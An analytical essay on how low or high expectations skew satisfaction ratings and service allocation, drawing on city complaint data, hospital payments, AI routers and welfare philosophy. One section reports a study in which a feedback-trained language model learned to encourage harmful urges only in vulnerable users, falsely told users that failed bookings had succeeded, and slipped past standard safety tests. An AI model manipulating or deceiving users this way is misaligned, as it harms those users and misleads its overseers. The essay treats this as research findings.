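Suppose a company has ten units of quality to divide between Grace, who expects 2, and Ruth, who expects 5. Each approves with probability σ(q − e), where σ is the logistic function, q is the quality she gets and e is the quality she expected. To keep the example simple, α, assimilation and reporting shifts are all zero.

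### Plenty and scarcity

With an equal split, each woman gets 5 units. Grace approves 95% of the time and Ruth 50%, which adds up to 1.45 expected approvals. If the company moves 1.5 units from Grace to Ruth, Grace gets 3.5 and Ruth gets 6.5. Each then gets 1.5 more than she expected and approves 82% of the time, for a total of 1.64. This split maximizes expected approvals, and it gives Grace about half as much as Ruth because Grace expected less.

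The result reverses if the company has only four units. An equal split yields 0.55 approvals, but giving all four to Grace yields 0.89. Grace then gets two units more than she expects and approves 88% of the time, while Ruth would probably disapprove even if she got all four.

The general condition compares the total quality available, Q, with the sum of the two expectations. Whatever the split, the two gaps add up to

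S = Q − (e_Grace + e_Ruth)

The logistic function is steepest at a gap of zero and flattens equally on both sides.

- If S is above zero, the best split gives each woman the same gap, S/2. Beyond her expectation, each further unit adds less approval than the one before, so favouring either woman lowers the total.
- If S is below zero, equal gaps give the lowest total of all. Below her expectation, each further unit adds more than the one before, so the company does best by concentrating everything on the woman who expects less.
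- If S is exactly zero, every split gives a total of 1.

The threshold here is seven units. Grace gets 2.05 units when 7.1 are available and all of them when 6.9 are available, although the choice barely affects the total this close to the threshold.

Putting the other terms of the score equation back in changes the size of the difference and possibly its direction. When the company has enough to equalise the two scores, Ruth gets more than Grace by

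[(β − γ)(e_Ruth − e_Grace) + (c_Grace − c_Ruth)] / (α + β)

If α and β are equal and the other terms are zero, a difference of 3 in expectations produces a difference of 1.5 in service. Politeness reduces the service Grace gets in the same way that low expectations do. But if assimilation is stronger than contrast, Grace is the harder of the two women to please and gets more service.

### Answering complaints instead of maximizing approval

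Many organisations work on whatever has the lowest ratings or the most complaints, rather than trying to maximize total approval. An organisation that did this for Grace and Ruth would shift quality from the more satisfied woman to the less satisfied one until both approved equally often.

| Units | Rule | Grace gets | Ruth gets | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Equal split | 5 | 5 | 1.45 |
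| 10 | Highest total approval | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.64 |
| 10 | Lowest approval first | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.64 |
| 4 | Equal split | 2 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | Highest total approval | 4 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 4 | Lowest approval first | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.36 |

The two rules agree when there are ten units to share but give opposite results when there are four. With four, answering the complaints produces the least approval of any split. Grace loses out under the complaint rule however many units there are, so a city that repairs what people complain about can be expected to neglect areas where residents demand little, even when money is short.

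### Why the difference lasts

It might seem that Grace's disadvantage would disappear once better service raised her expectations. It does not if the company always equalises the gaps. Suppose satisfaction is a concave function of the gap, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before, and both women move their expectations a fraction λ of the way towards what they have just received. Since both have the same gap g, both expectations rise by λg:

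(e_Ruth + λg) − (e_Grace + λg) = e_Ruth − e_Grace = 3

The initial difference of 3 never shrinks. Grace gets 3.5 and Ruth 6.5 in every round, and each eventually expects that amount. The low expectation Grace brought from an earlier service therefore leaves her permanently with less than Ruth in this one. The logistic function is concave above a gap of zero, so the same thing happens with thumbs when there are ten units to share.

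An equal split would remove the difference, and the company would lose very little. The table shows total approval when expectations close half the gap after each round.

| Round | Total if the company maximizes approval | Total with an equal split | Grace's expectation with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.45 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.32 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 4.6 |

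By the fourth round, the equal split produces almost as much satisfaction as the unequal one, because Grace has come to expect nearly as much as Ruth. But a company that tested the two policies for only one round would choose the unequal split.

When effort is scarce, maximizing thumbs ratings does not permanently favour one person. If Grace gets all four units, her expectation rises from 2 to 3 while Ruth's falls from 5 to 2.5. Ruth is now easier to please, so the next four units go to her. In the model, the company keeps switching between them, as long as neither woman leaves while she is being neglected.

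### Exit and voice

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to bad service. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He argued that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, depriving the organisation of its most effective critics.

Low expectations make both responses less likely, since someone who thinks a service is normal has no reason to leave or complain. But people can also be unhappy and do neither, because they may have nowhere else to go, like some of the Syrian patients, or may think complaining is pointless. An organisation that waits for complaints will neglect them in either case.

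#### Street repairs in Kansas City

Residents of more than a hundred North American cities can report potholes, fallen trees and other non-emergency problems through a "311" service. In *Bias in smart city governance*, Kontokosta and Hong (2020) compared such reports in Kansas City, Missouri, with the city's own inspections of 29,884 stretches of street. They divided the city into squares 500 metres wide and predicted the number of street complaints in each square from its number of properties and the length and condition of its streets. Residents complained less than predicted in 407 squares and more than predicted in 583.

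| | Fewer complaints than predicted | More complaints than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Median income | $35,626 | $76,768 |
| Black residents | 55% | 11% |
| Street condition (0 to 100) | 48 | 68 |
| Satisfaction with street maintenance (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 2.91 |
| Potholes repaired in 2017 | 644 | 958 |
| Median time from complaint to repair | 4 days | 4 days |

Two of these figures are uncertain, because the paper also gives 43 for the first street score and 985 for the second repair count.

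The quieter areas had worse streets, but this is partly a result of the method. It predicts more complaints where streets are worse, so an area with bad streets is more likely to fall short of its prediction. The satisfaction figures are more informative because the prediction does not use them. Residents of the quieter areas were less satisfied with their streets, so their silence did not mean they were content.

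This counts against low expectations as the main reason some areas complain less. Kontokosta and Hong suggest that people may be less likely to report a problem because they are used to it, or because they distrust the government. They found that the areas that complained less mostly reported more serious problems, such as the condition of buildings, and conclude that residents with many problems save their complaints for the worst ones. A satisfaction survey would have directed Kansas City to the right streets, but complaints did not.

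The evidence that areas where people complained less got fewer repairs for the same need is mixed. Dividing total repairs by all the squares in each group gives only 4% to 7% more repairs per square where people complained more. The paper's own averages, 2.91 and 2.40 repairs, are further apart, but they seem to leave out many squares. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods got 0.022 repairs per mile, compared with 0.034 in the next poorest quarter, where the streets were in almost the same condition. But the richest quarter got the fewest, at 0.016.

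Kontokosta and Hong also calculated how three rules would distribute about 1,665 repairs. The poorest quarter would get 413 if the city followed complaints alone and 543 if it went by street condition. Their preferred rule, which corrects complaints for each area's tendency to complain, would give it 626. This rule depends less on complaints than it appears to, because the correction divides by the area's actual number of street complaints. Where pothole complaints rise and fall with other street complaints, most of the information from residents cancels out.

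#### Fallen trees in New York

A city cannot see a problem that nobody has reported, so it is hard to tell a quiet area from one with few problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, solved this with repeat reports. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there, and any later reports reveal how often people report it:

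reporting rate = number of later reports / total days the problems stayed open after the first report

If 100 reports of fallen trees each stayed open for ten days, and people filed 50 more reports of the same trees in that time, the reporting rate would be 50/1,000, or 0.05 reports per tree per day. At that rate, a tree would lie for 20 days on average before anyone reported it. The method assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate, so it suits public problems better than private ones such as bedbugs in a flat.

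The researchers applied a fuller version, which accounts for the type of problem, to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. For a typical hazardous tree, the estimated delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For root damage, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Areas with more graduates, higher incomes and more white residents reported faster. Densely populated areas, where more people walk past each tree, also reported faster, but density did not explain the other differences.

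The city resolved the most dangerous tree problems within 2 days of when they occurred in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. Slow reporting was only part of the reason for the difference. People in the Bronx reported problems quickly and still waited a long time, so complaining does not always bring service.

Delays after a report may depend on the type of request rather than on who makes it. Hamel and Holliday (2024), in *Unequal Responsiveness in City Service Delivery*, analysed 42 million 311 calls. Rich, white neighbourhoods got faster responses on average, but not when the researchers compared requests of the same type. Other neighbourhoods tended to request work that takes longer. This fits the equal four-day repairs in Kansas City, but not the delays for equally dangerous trees in New York. The analysis doesn't cover the time before anyone calls.

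People can also stay silent about problems inside their own homes, such as a lack of heat. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared New York buildings in similar physical condition and found that complaints about heat and hot water varied with residents' socioeconomic status, household type and command of English.

Together, these studies provide good evidence that people in similar conditions complain at different rates, and some evidence that those who complain less wait longer. None of them measured expectations, but a city can act on these differences without knowing their cause. Liu and colleagues propose that New York's parks department rank jobs by when the problem probably began instead of when someone reported it, and send inspectors to areas that report slowly. Data-Smart City Solutions describes street scans that find defects whether or not residents use 311, but warns that each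 scan captures a single moment and cannot show what matters to residents.

Residents might also report more when their city responds more, and a study summarised by The Living Library found signs of this. If so, neglecting an area where people report little could lead them to report even less.

### Hospital payments tied to ratings

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, holds back about 2% of its payments to hospitals and redistributes the money according to a score that has included patients' ratings since the scheme began in 2011. The scheme rewards high approval, whereas a complaint system directs effort to where approval is low. If low expectations strongly inflated ratings, hospitals serving the poor should have gained money.

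In 2014 Medicare penalised 63% of safety-net hospitals, which treat many disadvantaged patients, compared with 51% of other hospitals, according to the figures in *Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment*. In *Safety-Net Hospitals More Likely Than Other Hospitals To Fare Poorly*, Gilman, Adams and colleagues attribute the difference to lower scores for patient experience and for following recommended procedures. By 2016 safety-net hospitals received a bonus on average rather than a penalty, but it was smaller than other hospitals' average bonus, the American Hospital Association (2017) reported.

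These results are consistent with the patient surveys, in which deprivation lowers ratings unless expectations fall much further than quality. They do not prove that the care was worse. Fierce Healthcare's *Safety-net hospitals face greater risk for Medicare penalties* describes a sample of 242 Californian hospitals. The 60 safety-net hospitals in it had lower average death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, yet were likely to score lower under the payment scheme. Patients may have noticed crowded wards or hurried staff, which death rates do not measure.

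*Association of the Medicare Value-Based Purchasing Program With Changes in Patient Care* found no sign, among 2,266 hospitals, that losing money over low ratings lowered ratings further. Safety-net hospitals had lower ratings throughout 2008 to 2019, but the gap did not change after payments began to depend on ratings. Under the scheme, the share of patients giving a rating of 9 or 10 grew by 0.49% a year at safety-net hospitals and by 0.42% at other hospitals. The sums at stake may have been too small to matter. The gap didn't narrow either, so paying for approval did not produce a special effort at the hospitals where approval was lowest.

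Giving ratings less weight might not help hospitals that serve poor patients. In *Medicare Beneficiaries' Perspectives on the Quality of Hospital Care*, Trenaman, Harrison and Hoch (2023) asked 1,025 people on Medicare what mattered when they chose a hospital. Respondents gave clinical outcomes 49% of the weight and patient experience 21%. The researchers estimate that using these weights might increase disparities between hospitals.

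### A model that learned whom to mislead

Training a language model on feedback could produce unequal treatment even when no resource is scarce. The model can write differently for each user without taking anything from the rest, whereas a city has to take a repair crew from one street to send it to another.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with users simulated by a language model. They repeatedly used KTO to train a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as the urge to use drugs. Some users, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged the urge, while the others rewarded sound advice.

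When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in conversations with those users but still gave the rest appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because each conversation began with background about the user, and this described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the effect did not depend on this particular description.

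The obvious safeguards worked poorly:

- Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.
- Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity gave the model trained with 2% gameable users about the same scores as the original.
- In another setting, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking.

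Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward harm. Their experiment therefore shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. Later work has not answered that question either, because Kongsilp also used simulated users and OpenAI did not report whether the April 2025 version of ChatGPT treated some people differently from others.

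Gameable users also differ from people who expect little because they prefer a different kind of reply, and training on their ratings pushes the model to write it. Grace expects little but prefers the same replies as Ruth, so her low expectations don't push the model toward worse replies, though saturation may weaken the push toward better ones. If good replies take more effort to produce than bad ones, her low expectations can push the model toward worse replies.

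### Who gets the costlier model

Good replies cost more when a company chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one. A program called a router makes this choice for each request. Suppose the cheap model would answer with quality 5 and the expensive one with quality 6, and the company will pay for the expensive model only if it raises the chance of a thumbs-up by at least 10 percentage points.

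| Quality, cheap → expensive | Grace's chance of approving | Ruth's chance of approving | Who gets the expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 6 | 95% → 98% | 50% → 73% | Ruth |
| 1 → 2 | 27% → 50% | 2% → 5% | Grace |

On the easier request, the router saves money by sending Grace's request to the cheaper model, because that model's answer already satisfies her. On a request so hard that both models do badly, it sends Ruth's request to the cheaper model, because neither answer would satisfy her. This is the same reversal as with ten units and four, and so far it is only a prediction.

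ChatGPT's router, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, learned partly from users' reactions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* states that the router's continuous training used measured correctness, how often people preferred particular responses, and when they switched models themselves. Switching is one way to express dissatisfaction, but someone who accepts a weak answer never switches, so the router could learn that the fast model was good enough for requests like hers. She may not know that she has a choice, since The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that most users are unaware that the models differ.

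OpenAI has not published how much each signal counted, or whether the router considered who was asking. Measured correctness would work against the prediction, because it does not depend on what a user expects. In *RouterArena* (2025), a comparison of routers on easy, medium and hard questions, GPT-5 spent much more on the hard ones. So it responded to difficulty, but test questions cannot show whether it would treat Grace and Ruth differently if they asked the same thing.

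Users' reactions affected the router's future. Fortune (2025) reported a backlash within days of GPT-5's launch in August 2025, which many people blamed on the router. About four months later, OpenAI removed the router from the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go, and gave those users a fast model by default. The Decoder reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but that the long waits reduced ChatGPT's daily users. OpenAI said it made the change because users on these plans preferred the ordinary chat experience. They could still select a reasoning model manually, and subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

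This decision gave the cheaper service to a group that seemed satisfied with it, much as the allocation model predicts. But running the expensive models for users who paid little or nothing also cost OpenAI money, which would be reason enough for the decision. Waiting time is also part of quality, so people who preferred quick answers were not necessarily accepting lower quality. Payment still determined access when GPT-6 reached ChatGPT in October 2026. Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* reports that Plus and Pro subscribers got a model called Sol, while free and Go users got the less capable Luna.

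A company could test the prediction by sending the same questions to its router from accounts whose users approve of almost everything and accounts whose users often complain or switch models. It could then compare how often each account gets the expensive model. To test for differences between languages, it would also need translations of equal difficulty and experts to grade the replies, because the users' own ratings might have skewed the router's choices.

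## Is disappointment a real loss of welfare?

A company that maximizes approval gives Ruth better service than Grace when it has plenty to share, because Ruth expects more. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on whether disappointing Ruth would do her real harm.

Suppose Ruth and her sister get identical care of quality 7 from the same nurse. Ruth expected a 9 and leaves disappointed, while her sister expected a 7 and leaves content. Both judge the visit correctly, answer honestly and recover equally fast. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether Ruth's welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, is lower than her sister's, and about how much a benevolent planner should care.

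Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, represent part of this disagreement with a number, π, which is either 1 or 0. Applied to a visit of quality q, their measure of welfare is

W = q + πg

The term g is the gain or loss relative to what the patient expected, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. A planner sets π to 1 if they think such gains and losses are part of welfare, or to 0 if they think they are a bias in the patient's judgement. In the table, each point above the expectation adds one point to g and each point below it subtracts two.

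| Patient | q | e | g | Welfare if π = 0 | Welfare if π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, poor care | 4 | 1 | +3 | 4 | 7 |
| Ruth, good care | 7 | 9 | −4 | 7 | 3 |
| Ruth's sister, good care | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If π is 1, Grace is four points better off than Ruth, even though Grace's care was three points worse. If π is 0, Ruth's disappointment doesn't affect her welfare.

### Disappointment as a pain

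The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought laws should produce as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and he counted disappointment as a pain. EBSCO's summary of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* lists it with desire and regret among his "pains of privation". In *Pannomial Fragments*, a set of drafts he was still working on in 1831, Bentham made the "disappointment-preventing principle" the only principle for the law of property. Someone who loses a house she counted on keeping suffers in a way that someone who never expected to own it does not. Bentham had used the same reasoning in 1795, when he proposed that the state should inherit from people without close relatives because distant relatives had not counted on the money.

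Bentham was mainly concerned with expectations that the law had created. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he calls security the main purpose of the law, because people can plan their lives only if they can rely on keeping what they have. Ruth's expectation of a 9 has no such backing unless the clinic promised her one.

Bentham also thought that other pains could outweigh disappointment. When he discussed making the rich pay for poor relief, he argued that leaving a destitute person to die was worse than disappointing someone who had more than he needed. He added in a footnote that if owners knew the deduction in advance, they would still have less money, but a different and lesser pain would replace their disappointment.

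Economists reach a similar position for a different reason. They usually measure welfare by the preferences that explain people's choices. If people will pay to avoid falling short of a reference point, avoiding the shortfall is worth something to them, and a planner who respects their choices will set π to 1.

This position accounts for Ruth's bad feelings, but it also gives her priority over Grace. One more point of quality adds 3 to Ruth's welfare (1 for the care and 2 for the smaller shortfall) but only 2 to Grace's. A planner who maximizes total welfare would therefore give the point to Ruth, and so would one who helps the worst-off person first, because Ruth's welfare is 3 and Grace's is 7. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this problem for equality of welfare in 1981, objecting that it would entitle people who develop expensive tastes to more resources than everyone else.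 Ruth may not have chosen her standards, but Grace would still miss out on better care because of them.

The problem is smaller if the planner looks beyond a single visit. Suppose each woman keeps getting the same care, and after every visit her expectation moves halfway towards the level of that care. Even with π at 1, Ruth's total welfare overtakes Grace's at the fifth visit. After 20 visits it is about 132, compared with 86 for Grace, because the disappointment fades while the difference in care remains. Counting disappointment in full most strongly favours people with high expectations when the planner considers only their latest experience, which is what a satisfaction survey measures.

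### Disappointment as a bias

A planner who sets π to 0 reasons that both sisters received the same care, and that Ruth's comparison with a 9 adds nothing to what she received or lost. Reck and Seibold treat the choice of π as a moral judgement, and work out which policies depend on it without saying which value is right.

In their model, a person chooses how much of a good to buy and dislikes falling below a reference point. Lowering the reference point has two effects. The direct effect is that she feels a smaller loss with the same amount of the good. The behavioural effect is that she may buy a different amount.

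If π is 1, only the direct effect matters for a small change, because she was already choosing what was best for her and a slightly different choice barely changes her welfare. If π is 0, the smaller feeling of loss does not count, but her choices may improve because she was buying too much of the good to avoid that feeling. Under Reck and Seibold's main assumptions, the two effects never change welfare in opposite directions, so a planner can often tell whether a lower reference point helps without deciding what π is.

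Reck and Seibold apply the model to German workers born in 1946, whose normal retirement age was 65. These workers were about 30 times as likely to retire in the month they turned 65 as the surrounding pattern of retirements would suggest, even though the pension rules rewarded working longer. Reck and Seibold conclude that workers treated 65 as a reference point and experienced later retirement as a loss of leisure. They then simulate two reforms that each delay retirement by an average of four and a half months. One raises the normal retirement age to 66, and the other raises the pension increase for each year of work past 65 from 6% to 10.4%.

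| Reform | Change in total welfare per worker, π = 0 | Change in total welfare per worker, π = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal retirement age of 66 | +€7,638 | +€8,749 |
| Larger pension increase for late retirement | +€8,219 | −€523 |

The totals include the effect on the pension system's finances. The first reform raises welfare for either value of π, because workers compare their retirement age with a later one. The second leaves the reference point at 65 and pays people to retire later, which costs them €8,743 each in felt losses. A planner who ignores those losses would set the yearly increase at 20.4%, while one who counts them would set it at 7.8%.

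A clinic visit differs from retirement because a patient usually cannot choose the quality of her care. If her expectations do not change her behaviour, they affect her welfare only through π. Persuading Ruth to expect a 7 would raise her welfare by 4 points if π is 1 and not at all if π is 0.

Patients sometimes act on their expectations, for example by seeking a second opinion. Reck and Seibold assume in their model that people have no other bias, but Grace may seek too little care because she doesn't know what a nurse should do. In that case, lowering her expectations further could harm her even if π is 0.

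The psychological evidence on whether these losses are real is mixed. Reck and Seibold cite an influential 2006 study by Kermer and colleagues, which found that people avoid losses because they overestimate how much a loss will hurt. If so, the pain is smaller than people's choices suggest. Reck and Seibold also cite later research suggesting that the pain of a loss is real and that people who manage their emotions become less averse to losses.

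Even the earlier finding would not justify ignoring Ruth's disappointment, because it concerns pain that people predict, and she has already had the visit and feels bad about it. Setting π to 0 implies that this feeling is not a harm at all, which is hard to believe if it spoils her week. A more reasonable planner would find out how upset she was and for how long, and give π a value between 0 and 1.

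### Contentment under deprivation

Jon Elster, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with Grace's contentment than with Ruth's disappointment. They argue that deprived people's reports of satisfaction are weak evidence that they are doing well.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster uses the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides it does not want them. He argues that a preference formed this way is not autonomous, because the lack of options produced it without the fox noticing. If people want only what an unjust system lets them have, satisfying their wants does not show that the system is just. Elster does not object to people deliberately teaching themselves to want what they can get, as the Stoics recommended. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) notes that few critics of adaptive preferences think we should ignore such preferences altogether.

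Sen's objection applies however the preference formed. People who have been deprived for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop hoping for more, so a measure of pleasure or satisfied desire will understate what they lack. He cites a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, whom Sen thought at least as deprived. He later pointed out that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the longest life expectancy, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were much shorter.

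The widows may have expected poor health, failed to recognize it, or thought they should not complain to an interviewer. These correspond to the three explanations for Grace's "very good". Sen's conclusion holds in each case, because a planner who relied on the answers would have sent help to the widowers first. He proposed judging people's lives instead by their capabilities, or what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished.

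Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had not been angry about it. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they became much more discontented and began demanding water, electricity and visits from a health worker. If π is 1, the programme made them worse off until the services improved. Nussbaum thinks it was progress, because they could now see what they lacked and press for it. She judges governments by whether they secure a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, for everyone.

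This seems right for Grace, who needs better care however pleased she is. But contentment can be poor evidence of welfare and still be worth something. A patient who gets the same poor care and is miserable about it seems worse off than Grace, and Sen can accept this because he counts happiness as one good among several.

The approach is less informative about Ruth. A planner with a list of capabilities would probably see that she received good care and look no further, although she may have cared about something the list leaves out. Grace could reasonably ask why the planner's list should take precedence over her own view of her life.

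### A person's own standard

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Wayne Sumner treats a person's own view of their welfare as authoritative when it is informed and autonomous. He argues that welfare is authentic happiness, meaning satisfaction with one's life that meets both conditions. The satisfaction is informed if learning the relevant facts would not change it, and autonomous if the values behind it do not come from manipulation or an oppressive upbringing.

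A planner can partly test whether a patient's satisfaction is informed. She could tell Grace that a nurse should measure a patient's blood pressure before changing the medicine, then ask again how satisfied she is. If Grace is now angry, her earlier contentment was not informed. If she still thinks the visit was fine, her view has more authority, though the planner would also need to know where her values came from. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds when they got more information, so Sumner and Nussbaum would probably agree about them. More information could also reduce Ruth's disappointment, for example if she learned that no clinic in the country provides a 9.

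Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences more directly in 2009, arguing that many are rational and worth acting on, and that the test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. Someone who gives up hope of becoming a concert pianist and comes to love teaching has adapted to her options, but few people would say her enjoyment does not count.

Bruckner admits that it is hard to say what kind of reflection is enough. People can endorse irrational preferences after thinking about them, but requiring them to know everything relevant would be too demanding. This matters for Grace because, however long she reflects, she will not discover that the nurse left out a check she has never heard of.

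A theorem from economics gives another reason not to dismiss adaptation. In *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker considers sequences of changes in which each step is an improvement by the preferences the person has at that point. He proves that, under some technical conditions, such a sequence can't lead back to where it started if preferences are adaptive, meaning that they shift towards what the person already has. If people instead grew tired of whatever they had, they could switch back and forth between two clinics and call each move an improvement. With adaptive preferences, we can therefore speak of progress even though preferences change along the way. The theorem is about which situations people prefer to others, so it does not make Grace's satisfaction score comparable with Ruth's.

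Serene Khader takes a middle position in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She calls a preference "inappropriately adaptive" if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. In her view, an aid worker who suspects that someone has such a preference should discuss it with that person instead of overriding it, because the person may know something the aid worker does not. Deprived people often choose sensibly among bad options. Some of the least satisfied Syrian patients in the study by McGrath and colleagues would return to the service because they had nowhere else to go, so their standards may not have been low.

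Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that if typical adaptive preferences are a problem, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are a problem.

Two more patients illustrate why he may be right. The first has always had good care, but a misleading leaflet convinces her that nurses don't need to measure blood pressure, and she is now as content with Grace's clinic as Grace is. The second lives in a remote village, knows exactly what a city hospital offers, and has come to prefer the local nurse. Only the second has adapted to her options, but the first patient's contentment is more doubtful because she knows less about good care. If this is generally true, a survey meant to identify unreliable satisfaction should ask patients what they know about good care as well as how poor their past care has been.

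### Lowering expectations to raise satisfaction

A hospital that wants happier patients can improve its care or persuade them to expect less. For Ruth, with π at 1, one more point of quality adds 3 to welfare and one less point of expectation adds 2. A leaflet that lowered her expectations by a point would therefore add two-thirds as much welfare as a one-point improvement in care, probably at a tiny fraction of the cost. With π at 0, the leaflet adds nothing to her welfare unless she acts on it. A hospital that maximizes satisfaction would still benefit from printing it if contrast is stronger than assimilation, though the Hometown replications give some reason to doubt that it is.

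Whether the leaflet is acceptable depends on its contents. If patients will wait four hours, telling them so lets them bring a book, arrange childcare or go elsewhere. These benefits count whatever the value of π. As with Bentham's deduction, the forecast spares patients the shock, but they still have to wait.

If the hospital tells patients to expect a six-hour wait when it expects four, those who stay will be pleasantly surprised, and a planner who sets π to 1 would count this as a gain. But some people who needed care will have gone home. Sumner would also object that the satisfaction depends on a false belief.

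A third leaflet might tell patients that they have no right to prompt care. This would lower both the standard of care they expect and the standard they think they deserve. Sen and Nussbaum's arguments apply most strongly to this leaflet, because patients who no longer think they are owed better care are less likely to demand it.

The German pension reform shows how an institution can gain from lowering people's expectations while those people lose. In practice, a higher normal retirement age comes with a pension cut for people who retire before it. With the cut included, Reck and Seibold estimate that the average worker loses €2,379 if π is 0 and €1,268 if π is 1. Total welfare still rises, but only because the pension system gains about €10,000 per worker. A hospital could similarly gain at its patients' expense if it announced lower standards and then cut its staff.

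Taken literally, Reck and Seibold's simplest model implies that the government should raise the normal retirement age as far as it can, but they give reasons not to. Workers might not believe that 80 is a normal age to retire. Lowering one expectation can also raise another, since people who expect to work longer may expect to have more money. When the model allows for this, the estimated gain with π at 1 falls from €8,749 to €2,713. In the published version, Reck and Seibold (2026) claim a benefit only for small ("local") increases from the present age.

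### Counting the feeling without giving it a claim

A planner can accept that Ruth's disappointment makes her life go worse and still deny that it entitles her to more care. Thomas Scanlon's *Preference and Urgency* (1975) distinguishes how strongly someone wants something from how strong a claim he has to other people's help in getting it. Someone might be willing to go hungry to build a monument to his god, but that doesn't make his claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help with getting enough food.

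On this view, the planner would give the next nurse to Grace's clinic because its care is worse. Ruth would get an explanation, an apology if one is due, and a more accurate idea of what to expect next time. The planner would use quality to decide where effort goes, and disconfirmation, the β(p − e) term in the score equation, to decide what needs explaining. A system that simply maximizes ratings cannot make this distinction, because it puts more effort into whoever will respond with a higher score, whether the increase comes from quality or disconfirmation.

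If the clinic promised Ruth a 9 and she turned down another clinic because of it, she has a complaint that her sister Grace does not, even though they got the same care. The complaint rests on what the clinic said and what Ruth gave up, as with the lawful expectations that Bentham wanted to protect. But people used to good service often have high expectations without any promise, so this exception for promises would not restore Ruth's general advantage over Grace.

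A practical difficulty with the split view is that explanations also take staff time. If a nurse spends an hour reassuring Ruth, she cannot spend it treating Grace. The planner therefore still has to decide how much care to give up to prevent disappointment. One option is to use disappointment only as a tie-breaker between patients whose care is about equally good. Disappointment would then count for something, but it could not outweigh Grace's three missing points of quality.

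The planner should also check whether Ruth is right before treating her disappointment as a feeling to manage. Patients who know what good care is like may notice faults that others miss. If Ruth has found a fault, it lowers q for every patient who gets the same treatment, including those who are content.

### Equivalent income

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has developed a measure called equivalent income, which uses people's own preferences but not their levels of satisfaction. The planner first picks a reference quality of care, q*. A person's equivalent income is the income that, with care of quality q*, she would consider as good as her present income and care. It equals her present income minus the most she would pay to move from her present care to q*.

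Satisfaction surveys can help to estimate it. Suppose a person's satisfaction with her life is

s = a ln(y) + bq + constant

where y is her income, and a and b are the weights she gives to the logarithm of income and to care. Her equivalent income y* has to give the same satisfaction with care of quality q* as y gives with q. The constant is on both sides and cancels out, leaving

y* = y × exp(−(b/a)(q* − q))

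Leniency is part of the constant, so the result depends only on the trade-off between care and income, not on low expectations or politeness. Koen Decancq, Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert used satisfaction data from a Russian survey in this way.

The table gives equivalent incomes when q* is 8 and both women earn €2,000 a month.

| Patient | q | b/a | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 0.05 | €1,902 |
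| Ruth, if shortfalls count double | 7 | 0.075 | €1,855 |
| Grace | 4 | 0.05 | €1,637 |
| Grace, if she misses most differences in quality | 4 | 0.0125 | €1,902 |

In the first and third rows, Grace is worse off than Ruth, even if Grace is more satisfied. The second row accounts for Ruth's disappointment. When her care is below what she expected, she gives each point of care more weight, so she would pay more for an improvement. This lowers her equivalent income by €47, far too little to make her worse off than Grace. A planner who considers the extra weight a bias can use the first row instead.

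The last row is more troubling because, if Grace cannot see what is wrong with her care, she will pay little to improve it and will count as being as well off as Ruth. Equivalent income removes the effect of a low expectation on her score but not the effect of ignorance on her preferences. Fleurbaey wants to use people's considered preferences, so a planner would have to tell Grace what a good visit includes before asking what she would give up for one. Even then, she might name a small sum because she values other things more or doubts she would ever get the better visit.
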